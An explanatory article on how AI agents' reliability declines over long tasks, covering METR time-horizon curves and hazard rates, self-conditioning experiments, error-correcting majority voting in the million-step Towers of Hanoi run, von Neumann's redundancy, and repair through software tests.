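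The logistic and Weibull curves differ only twofold at 99 percent here because both have to pass through the same two points. Ord reports that when Hamilton fitted each curve to the task results themselves, the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, even though the logistic fitted slightly better, but he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

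None of these curves is reliable at very high success rates. The Weibull curve that fits people's results on long tasks well puts their 99 percent horizon at less than a tenth of a second, but people can obviously do some things that take longer than that and fail less than 1 percent of the time. The low $k$ comes mostly from how success declines over minutes and hours, and there is no reason the same formula should hold for tasks that take seconds.

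An agent may also fail a small share of tasks however short they are, because it misreads an instruction or a tool breaks, and no curve of this shape allows for that. METR took its 99.5 percent ceiling from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. If an agent failed 2 percent of all tasks for such reasons, it would have no 99 percent horizon, and giving it shorter tasks wouldn't help.

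For the agent in the table, the half-life model predicts about one failure in 1,000 two-minute tasks, the logistic curve about five and the Weibull about ten. Testing the agent on 1,000 varied tasks of that length would be enough to distinguish the half-life model from the Weibull, if the scoring had almost no mistakes. Few developers have a reason to build such a test, since most benchmarks concentrate on tasks that models can't yet do.

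### A falling hazard rate without self-correction

A $k$ below 1 means that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. This could happen because the agent finds its mistakes and corrects them, but a falling risk doesn't by itself show that. If agents did correct themselves, they would become safer the longer they worked, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants to leave one alone for weeks.

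But METR records only whether the agent succeeded at the end of each task, so it never observes the hazard rate within a task. The curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Reading it as a history of failure over time assumes that a ten-minute task is like the first ten minutes of a two-hour task. The tasks may differ in other ways, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce a similar falling curve.

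Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent never repairs anything, and on each task its hazard rate is constant. Its average success rate is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-t/600} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-t/30},$$

with $t$ in minutes. The 50 percent horizon is 97 minutes and the 80 percent horizon is about 20. A Weibull curve through those two points has a $k$ of about 0.73, well within Hamilton's range for the best models.

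The hazard rate we would infer from this average curve falls from 1.2 percent per minute at the start to about 0.26 percent after two hours and 0.13 percent after four. It falls even though the agent becomes no less error-prone, because at long task lengths the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks and almost all its successes come from easy ones.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, writing that a constant hazard rate might hold for every task even if the average over tasks hid it. The later finding that $k$ is below 1 for every model doesn't rule this out. All the models attempted largely the same tasks, so if some tasks are harder than their length suggests, they would lower every model's $k$. Errors in the human times would have a similar effect, since a task whose human time METR underestimates will look unusually hard for its length.

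Zhao proves more generally that whenever the 80 percent horizon on a logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates reproduces the curve exactly. Claude Opus 4.5, with a ratio of 0.09, and the agent in the extrapolation above, with a ratio of 0.19, both meet this condition. Other mixtures, in which the hazard rate rises within every task, produce the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

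Self-correction does not necessarily make the hazard rate fall during a task. An agent that repairs the same large share of its errors throughout a task has a low but constant hazard rate, so its half-life is longer but $k$ is still 1. The hazard rate would fall only if the agent got better at avoiding or repairing errors as it worked, for example by learning how a codebase works.

### Data that could separate the explanations

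There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If success depended only on task length and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent. They also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Extra minutes in that range add little risk of failure, which could make the hazard rate per minute appear to fall.

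This shows that the mixture is real, but not that it explains all of the low $k$. We can test that with another use of repeated runs. On a task with a constant hazard rate, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is $2^{-t/h} \times 2^{-t/h} = 2^{-2t/h}$, the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This is true of every task in the mixture, so it is also true of the average.

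In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds on 73 percent of 30-minute tasks. If it attempts each task twice, both runs succeed on 59 percent of them, which equals its single-run success rate on one-hour tasks. Suppose instead that all tasks of a given length are equally hard and the hazard rate really falls. A single run still succeeds 73 percent of the time, but two runs both succeed only 54 percent of the time. That matches the single-run success rate on 79-minute tasks, which are more than twice the original length. In general, a match at more than double the original length suggests a falling hazard rate, and a match at less than double suggests a rising one.

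Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling hazard rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard rate. For GPT-5, the match came at about 1.2 times the original length. In METR's newer data, the result depended on which tasks Zhao included. When he included only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

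I see the rising hazard rate as a possibility worth testing. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Two runs might also agree because they shared a fault in METR's equipment, though Zhao tried to reduce this problem by comparing runs from different batches. The paper is a recent preprint by one author, who says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting. Failing to find a falling hazard rate also doesn't rule one out.

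Even a clear result could mean either that errors accumulate within a task or that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, measured reliability per step. It reported that the hazard rate accelerates and that success could collapse within as few as sixteen steps that the agent chose for itself.

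To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give agents the same task at several lengths and run each version many times. Because the kind of work would stay the same, a change in the failure rate could not come from a change in the mix of tasks. Zhao also suggests planting errors partway through. If the agent finds and repairs a planted error, that is direct evidence of self-correction. If it makes more mistakes after the error than on a clean copy of the same task, the error is causing further errors.

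## An experiment on long execution: whether earlier errors cause later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had already tested the effect of planted errors. They used a task so simple that most language models get a single step right almost every time. The task tests only execution, meaning carrying out a plan the model already has. They suspected that other researchers were blaming poor reasoning for failures that came from execution mistakes on long but easy tasks.

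### Keeping a running total

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the new total. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs.

Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs and had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

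Under the serial success formula, a 50 percent chance of success over 15 turns means an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn, well short of nearly perfect. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The first turn is easier because the total is still zero and the model only has to look up a number. The models also broke the required answer format in roughly a tenth of samples, which counted as an error. Qwen3-8B did this more often because it tried to work out the sum inside the answer field.

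The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. Looking up the numbers while keeping the total was much harder. Larger models lasted many more turns than small ones, even though the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

### Horizon length as a function of accuracy per step

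Sinha and colleagues also turned the serial success formula around to give the task length that a model can manage. If accuracy per step is $p$ and we require a success rate of $s$, then $p^H = s$, and so

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$ and accuracy near 100 percent, this reduces to the earlier rule of about $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, or 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. The rate of change is

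$$\frac{dH_{0.5}}{dp} \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-p)^2}.$$

Because the error rate is squared in the denominator, the same small gain in accuracy has a much larger effect when a model is already accurate. The table shows how much an extra tenth of a percentage point adds.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 50% horizon after a gain of 0.1 points | Steps gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.58 | 6.65 | 0.07 |
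| 99% | 69 | 77 | 8 |
| 99.8% | 346 | 693 | 347 |

For the horizon to double from 64 steps to 128 and then to 256, accuracy per step has to rise from 98.9 percent to 99.5 and then 99.7. On a chart of single-step accuracy, progress would seem to be slowing to a stop while the feasible length of tasks kept doubling, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

Requiring a higher chance of success shortens the horizon by the same ratios as in the half-life model, so a model with 99.9 percent accuracy per step can complete only about 10 steps with a 99 percent chance of making no errors. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to intuition, and their experiment contradicts its assumption that accuracy stays constant.

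### Planting errors in the model's history

In the running-total task, accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. This could happen because the text the model works from gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format. They chose what share were wrong and measured the model's accuracy at a later turn, usually turn 100.

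The experiment scored only the latest update, so a wrong total did not automatically make every later answer wrong. If the history gave a total of 60 when the true total was 57, and the next number was 10, then 70 counted as correct.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with a fully correct history, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. It fell consistently further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

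Taken literally, the scoring rule would also penalise a model that ignored a wrong total and restored the true one, but that probably doesn't explain the result. Without writing out their working, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers in a single turn, so they could hardly have recalculated the total of 100 numbers.

**Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.** Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. Their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors.

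**Thinking models did not self-condition.** Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train these models to reason in writing before they answer. At turn 100, Qwen3's thinking models were about equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. One possible reason is that the training favours correct answers over likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

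Gemma3 models that had only been told to reason step by step did self-condition. But their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two reasons matters.

Sinha and colleagues tried several other remedies:

- Asking models to recheck the total before each turn gave mixed results. It helped Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text soon filled the space they had to work in. Qwen3's thinking models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.
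- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, which isn't true of most projects.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do at once. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could be given together and still add up their values correctly at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, fell short of that rate with four words, while R1, the thinking model built on it, achieved it with more than 100. The right-hand column below shows the results as error rates, calculated with the serial success formula.

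| Thinking model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are the errors left after any corrections the model made while reasoning, because only the final total counted.

### Ross and Bagnell on learning by imitation

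Robotics researchers had studied a similar problem long before. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed programs that learn a task by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive this way is trained only on situations a good driver gets into. Once it drifts toward the edge of the road, it has few relevant examples to go by, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

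Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the program errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in situations the expert would meet. If it always recovered at once, it would make about $\varepsilon T$ wrong steps. In the worst case, it gets every step after its first mistake wrong, so an early mistake leads to nearly $T$ wrong steps. Ross and Bagnell proved that the total number of wrong steps can then grow with $\varepsilon T^2$.

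With an error rate of 0.1 percent, a program that never recovers from an error will take about 0.055 wrong steps on average in a 10-step task and about 4.9 in a 100-step task, which is about 90 times as many. A program that recovers at once would take only ten times as many wrong steps in the longer task.

Growth with the square of the task's length is an upper limit, and better training can avoid it. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the program act and asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. The program then learns what to do after its own mistakes, and under suitable conditions its total error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Reinforcement learning likewise trains a language model on its own output, including its mistakes, which may be part of why Qwen3's thinking models did not self-condition.

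Self-conditioning differs from the mechanism in Ross and Bagnell's result, which concerns errors that make the situation harder, as when a driver drifts to the edge of the road. In the running-total task, adding 10 to a wrong total of 60 is no harder than adding it to the correct total of 57, so self-conditioning seems to come from the model continuing a pattern of errors. An agent working on a real project could have both problems.

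### Where long runs broke in 2026 studies

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. In all four, success dropped sharply beyond some length, which was shorter for websites and robot arms than for operating systems and databases.

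The table gives their results for the robot arms. The last column shows what we would expect for GPT-5-mini if each level added a part as hard as the shortest task and the parts failed independently.

| Task length | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini if parts failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| Second level | 26% | 41% | 86% |
| Third level | 11% | 26% | 79% |
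| Longest | 4% | 7% | 74% |

The fall is much steeper than independent failures would produce, but self-conditioning on failed movements cannot be the cause. The model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved, so its input included no failed movements. More likely, the longer tasks were harder to plan or their parts interfered with each other. The success rate on separate parts can therefore poorly predict success on the whole task, even when no error causes another.

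Several studies have looked for where failed runs go wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and also found that failures began early, typically 18 percent of the way through. In 68 of those runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An AI model did this labelling, and the study did not measure how far human annotators would agree with it.

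The point at which agents go wrong also depends on the kind of task. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps and found that agents answering questions tended to go wrong at the start. On tasks that used tools heavily, agents tended to fail later, when they broke a rule.

Independent errors can produce early failures even if agents are no more error-prone at the beginning. Suppose an agent has a constant 5 percent chance of error at every step and can't repair anything. On 100-step tasks, half of its failed runs would have their first error by step 14. Studies of failed runs also leave out early errors that agents repaired before going on to succeed.

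In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 61 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66 percent. On web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 recovered from 33 percent.

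After an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type, compared with 48 percent of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But a type of error that an agent has already recovered from is probably one of the easier types, which would produce the same difference without any learning.

Partial recovery did little to help agents complete tasks. They completed 60 percent of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18 percent when they recovered from some, and 21 percent when they recovered from none. These figures fit the view in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that when a long run fails, the cause is often a single unrepaired mistake, although the paper acknowledges that its method simplifies failures with several causes. Small models can do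 much worse. When *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two agent benchmarks, 79 and 96 percent of the model's runs contained errors, and it did not consistently notice or repair them.

None of these studies repeats the planted-error test on real work. Sinha and colleagues read another group's notes on failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that 20 to 48 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. That is suggestive, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it still lacks the skill to avoid it.

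### Whether independence is too hopeful or too pessimistic

Whether the formula for independent errors gives the right chance of a flawless run depends partly on which steps the error rate is measured on. Suppose an agent errs at 1 percent of steps while its history is clean and at 10 percent of steps after its first mistake. Its chance of 100 flawless steps is still 37 percent, the same as if its errors were independent at 1 percent, because self-conditioning begins only after the first error. But its average error rate over all its 100-step runs is about 4.3 percent. Putting that average into the formula gives a chance of only about 1 percent, which is far too low.

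For work that can tolerate a few mistakes, assuming that errors are independent instead overstates reliability. The self-conditioning agent would finish 100 steps with no more than three errors about 50 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for an agent with a constant 1 percent error rate.

For models that answer without reasoning, an error rate measured over the first few steps underestimates the error rate later in the task. Their accuracy falls as the task gets longer, even when the earlier steps contain no errors, and it falls further once they have made mistakes. Making the models larger helps only with the decline caused by length.

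For thinking models, the evidence that earlier errors cause later ones is much weaker, and the fact that the formula ignores repair probably matters more. If an agent permanently repairs about two thirds of its errors, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on computer tasks, only a third do lasting damage, and the formula underestimates its horizon by a factor of about three. This holds only if the agent can go back and correct its work, and if the parts of the task are no harder together than separately. The HORIZON results show that forecasts can be far too optimistic when the parts are harder together.

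## A million steps without an error: correction by repeated voting

An agent that makes mistakes on 0.2 percent of steps and can't correct them has a 50 percent chance of getting through about 350 steps without one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports that a system built on a model with roughly that error rate completed 1,048,575 steps without a mistake. At each step, the system asked the model the same question several times and used the answer that got ahead of the others in votes.

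### One model call for each move

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $D$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six discs (31 or 63 moves), and their success rate fell to zero with more discs.

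Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for each move. Each call contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, the model had to move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disc. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and software passed both to the next call. Because no call included the reasoning from earlier ones, there was little room for self-conditioning.

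Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would solve this puzzle, but they wanted a test of execution that they could make as long as they liked, with a known right answer at every step. Knowing the answers let them measure each model's error rate on a sample of steps and project the cost of a full run. The table shows some of their projections for a 95 percent chance of a flawless run. The third column shows how many votes ahead an answer had to be before the system accepted it.

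| Model | Error rate per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 votes | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 votes | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 votes | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 votes | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 votes | $71,200 |

The run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning OpenAI model, instead of gpt-oss-20B because the service offering gpt-oss-20B was less dependable. GPT-4.1 nano costs less per token but would have needed so many votes that the run would have cost twelve times as much.

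The software threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested another. Long answers were usually a sign of confused reasoning. About 10 percent of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1 percent of shorter ones. The format check also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 discs exactly once.

### The voting formula

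Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability $p$ and one particular wrong answer with probability $1-p$. Voting stops when either answer is $k$ votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it contains $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and its probability is $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $w$ is. Since every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, the same ratio holds for the totals, and so

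$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.998$, a single vote is 499 times as likely to be right as wrong. Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of choosing the right answer by 499.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong choice at one step | Chance of any error in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | practically certain |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 98.5% |
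| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 0.002% |

Without voting, the chance of finishing with no errors would be about one in $10^{912}$. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes makes the run only about three times as expensive, because nearly every step ends after the first three votes.

The same calculation shows how the required lead depends on the length of the task. If we accept a small chance $\delta$ of any error over $n$ steps, we need a lead of about

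$$k \approx \frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)},$$

rounded up. The number of steps appears only inside a logarithm, so multiplying it by a thousand adds a fixed amount to $k$. The table gives the lead required for a 95 percent chance of a flawless run.

| Steps | $p = 0.998$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 million | 3 | 8 | 42 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 11 | 59 |

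Even a model that is wrong 40 percent of the time could in principle complete a million steps, though it would need about 210 votes at each one.

The method depends on voting often. If each sample covered a block of 1,000 moves, only about one in seven samples would be fully correct, and by Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula the run would cost about seven times as much. With blocks of 10,000 moves, it would cost roughly 500 million times as much, because two samples would almost never agree. Voting on complete solutions therefore does little for long tasks.

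### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The mathematician John von Neumann had worked on the same problem for computer hardware. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), he asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that each fail at a known rate. He showed that a simple memory circuit made of such parts gradually loses its contents, until it is as likely to be wrong as right.

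He proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and restoring the majority's signal after every operation. If each part failed 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in about 3 percent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in two or three out of ten billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25 percent larger would make the computer about 1,600 times as reliable. The redundancy again grows roughly with the logarithm of the reliability required.

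Von Neumann's scheme worked only if each part failed less than about 1.07 percent of the time. Above that rate, even very large bundles would leave a substantial risk of error, because the parts that restored the signal could fail too. In the Hanoi experiment, ordinary software counted the votes and practically never miscounted, so the method can tolerate a much less reliable model.

Von Neumann assumed that the parts failed independently, and called it "an unrealistic assumption" that the failure rate was constant and unaffected by previous inputs. He also warned of a machine that "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". His remedy was to shuffle the wires between operations so that errors did not keep returning to the same parts.

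### Steps at which the wrong answer wins

The voting formula uses one value of $p$ for the whole task, but a task can fail at its hardest step. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Requiring a lead of three reduces the chance of choosing correctly from 40 percent to 23 percent, and a lead of ten reduces it to under 2 percent. (If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can still win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.)

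If a fraction $q$ of steps are like this, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is at most about $(1-q)^n$, however many votes we take. This is the same serial success formula, with hard steps in place of random errors. For a 95 percent chance of completing a million steps, no more than about one step in 20 million can be like this. Voting therefore keeps occasional slips from compounding, but it doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

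Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 steps twice and found no step that it got wrong both times. But a sample of this size could easily have missed a problem affecting one step in 10,000, and the full task would contain about a hundred such steps.

Errors in the full run clustered somewhat. If they had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at one or two steps at most. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number.

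One step took 18 votes. In the sample answers Meyerson and colleagues published for it, the model mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one and made an illegal move. The wrong votes were split between two answers that had the same move but wrote the resulting position differently. If the two had matched, their votes would have counted together against the right answer. Meyerson and colleagues saw no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder, and they warn that one such step can make a long task fail.

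In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same kind of voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places. They also gave the model the strategy, used a separate call for each move and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76 percent of the time with 11 pieces on each side, but only 16 percent with 12, when the solution takes just 168 moves.

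Most moves caused almost no errors, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time. Typically it lost count while copying a long row of identical pieces and left one out. The Hanoi discs have numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might reduce these errors, though they did not test it. If they are right, whether voting works can depend on how the problem is written.

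Unlike the original method, this test did not discard suspicious answers. Pushkin and Abbé say it is unclear whether discarding them would catch errors the model makes consistently. In this puzzle it probably would have caught many of them, because a program can easily count the pieces, much as the Hanoi software checked that every disc was present. But that would be an external check, which requires someone to know a rule that correct answers obey.

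Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy gives the model a little more context. When the votes on a move disagree, the system prompts the model to work out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any sequence that conflicts with moves it has already accepted, then holds a vote among the rest. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces from 16 to 56 percent but used about four times as many tokens. Because the extra work starts only when the first votes disagree, the method misses errors on which the votes are unanimous. On the longest puzzle they gave GPT-5.2, this happened so often that they had to increase the number of first votes to 70.

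### More votes and different voters

Errors that voters share also limit what a larger vote can achieve. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes a correlated group is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that above about 3.3. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

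One response is to make the voters differ. In Checkers Jumping, different models mostly struggled with different moves, so a mixed group might get past the hard ones. But *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving one model varied reasoning strategies did not solve the problem in mathematics, and on factual questions even different models often share misconceptions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

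Voting can also make a single model worse. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking mathematical solutions step by step. On one measure, voting lowered gpt-oss-20B's score from 76 to 32 percent because the model consistently applied the wrong rule. The same model had the lowest projected cost on the Hanoi puzzle, so a model's suitability for voting on one task is a poor guide to its suitability on another.

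Sometimes the right answer isn't among the candidates. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered each question 16 times. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 in only 43 percent of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing among those answers would have failed in the other 57 percent.

### Work without a known plan

The Hanoi position and the previous move contain everything the model needs to choose the next move. Ordinary work rarely divides into steps this self-contained. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, splits a tax decision into five parts, including classifying the sale and finding the right country and rate. A wrong classification can cause errors in every later part. Repeated votes on the rate would then agree firmly on the rate for the wrong kind of sale.

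Someone also has to design the steps. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) argues for splitting tasks and handing the predictable parts to ordinary code, but acknowledges that people must build and maintain the software this requires. A fixed rule can also fail in situations its designer did not expect. The measurements behind the paper's argument come from a single field.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step toward having the model make the plan, in a small experiment on multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 percent of those of two six-digit numbers. Multiplication problems still have one exact answer and a well-known method, however. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are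 important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps.

In open-ended work, software also can't count votes by matching answers, because two good research reports will never match word for word. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has an agent combine several attempts at a long task into one response. The agent's instructions are to choose the more defensible position when attempts conflict, and to keep an important point even if only one attempt includes it.

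That is sensible for a report, since the best idea may occur in only one attempt, but the voting formula no longer applies. The result now depends on the judgment of the agent that combines the attempts, and any mistake it makes in doing so goes into the final response. Von Neumann had noticed the same limit in machines: a machine whose output comes from a single part can be no more reliable than that part.

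## Software projects that agents run for days: correction by tests

Voting fails at any step where a model keeps making the same mistake. A test can catch such a mistake because it runs the program, and the program's behavior doesn't depend on the model's prediction. In the first half of 2026, engineers at Anthropic and at the coding company Cursor relied on tests to keep agents working on large software projects for one to two weeks.

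The agents work in a loop. An agent changes the code, runs the tests and reads the failure message, which often names the file and line at fault. It then fixes the code and runs the tests again. If the fix makes things worse, the agent can restore any earlier version, because programmers save each set of changes (a "commit") in a system such as Git.

### How repair changes the arithmetic

Suppose an agent makes an error at a share $e$ of steps, and finds and repairs a share $r$ of those errors. Only a share $e(1-r)$ of steps then does lasting damage. By the serial success formula, the agent has an even chance of finishing with no lasting error after

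$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\left(1 - e(1-r)\right)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e(1-r)} \text{ steps.}$$

The table uses an error rate of 1 percent per step.

| Share of errors repaired | Even-odds point | Chance of 1,000 steps with no lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 50% | 138 steps | 0.7% |
| 90% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99% | about 6,900 steps | 90% |
| 99.9% | about 69,000 steps | 99% |

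Repairing 99 percent of errors helps as much as making the agent err 100 times less often. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Jason Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, uses the agent's error rate and the share of errors repaired to argue against long unsupervised runs. He points out that even 99.9 percent reliability per step, after repairs, is far from guaranteeing success on a long task. In his experience, each further tenfold cut in failures is as hard as the last, so he expects that longer runs won't justify checks that good.

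An agent can't repair an error that no test detects. If the tests catch 95 percent of errors and the agent repairs all of those, the number of steps it can run before its chance of success falls to 50 percent increases only 20-fold, to about 1,400.

Repairs can also cause new errors. If each repair causes $b$ on average, one original error leads to $1 + b + b^2 + \dots = 1/(1-b)$ errors in total. That is two errors when $b$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If $b$ is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and the agent can't keep up with the repairs.

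### Self-correction with and without an external check

Early research found that models were poor at correcting themselves unaided. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent. When they used the known answers to stop it from revising correct work, its accuracy rose to 97.5 percent.

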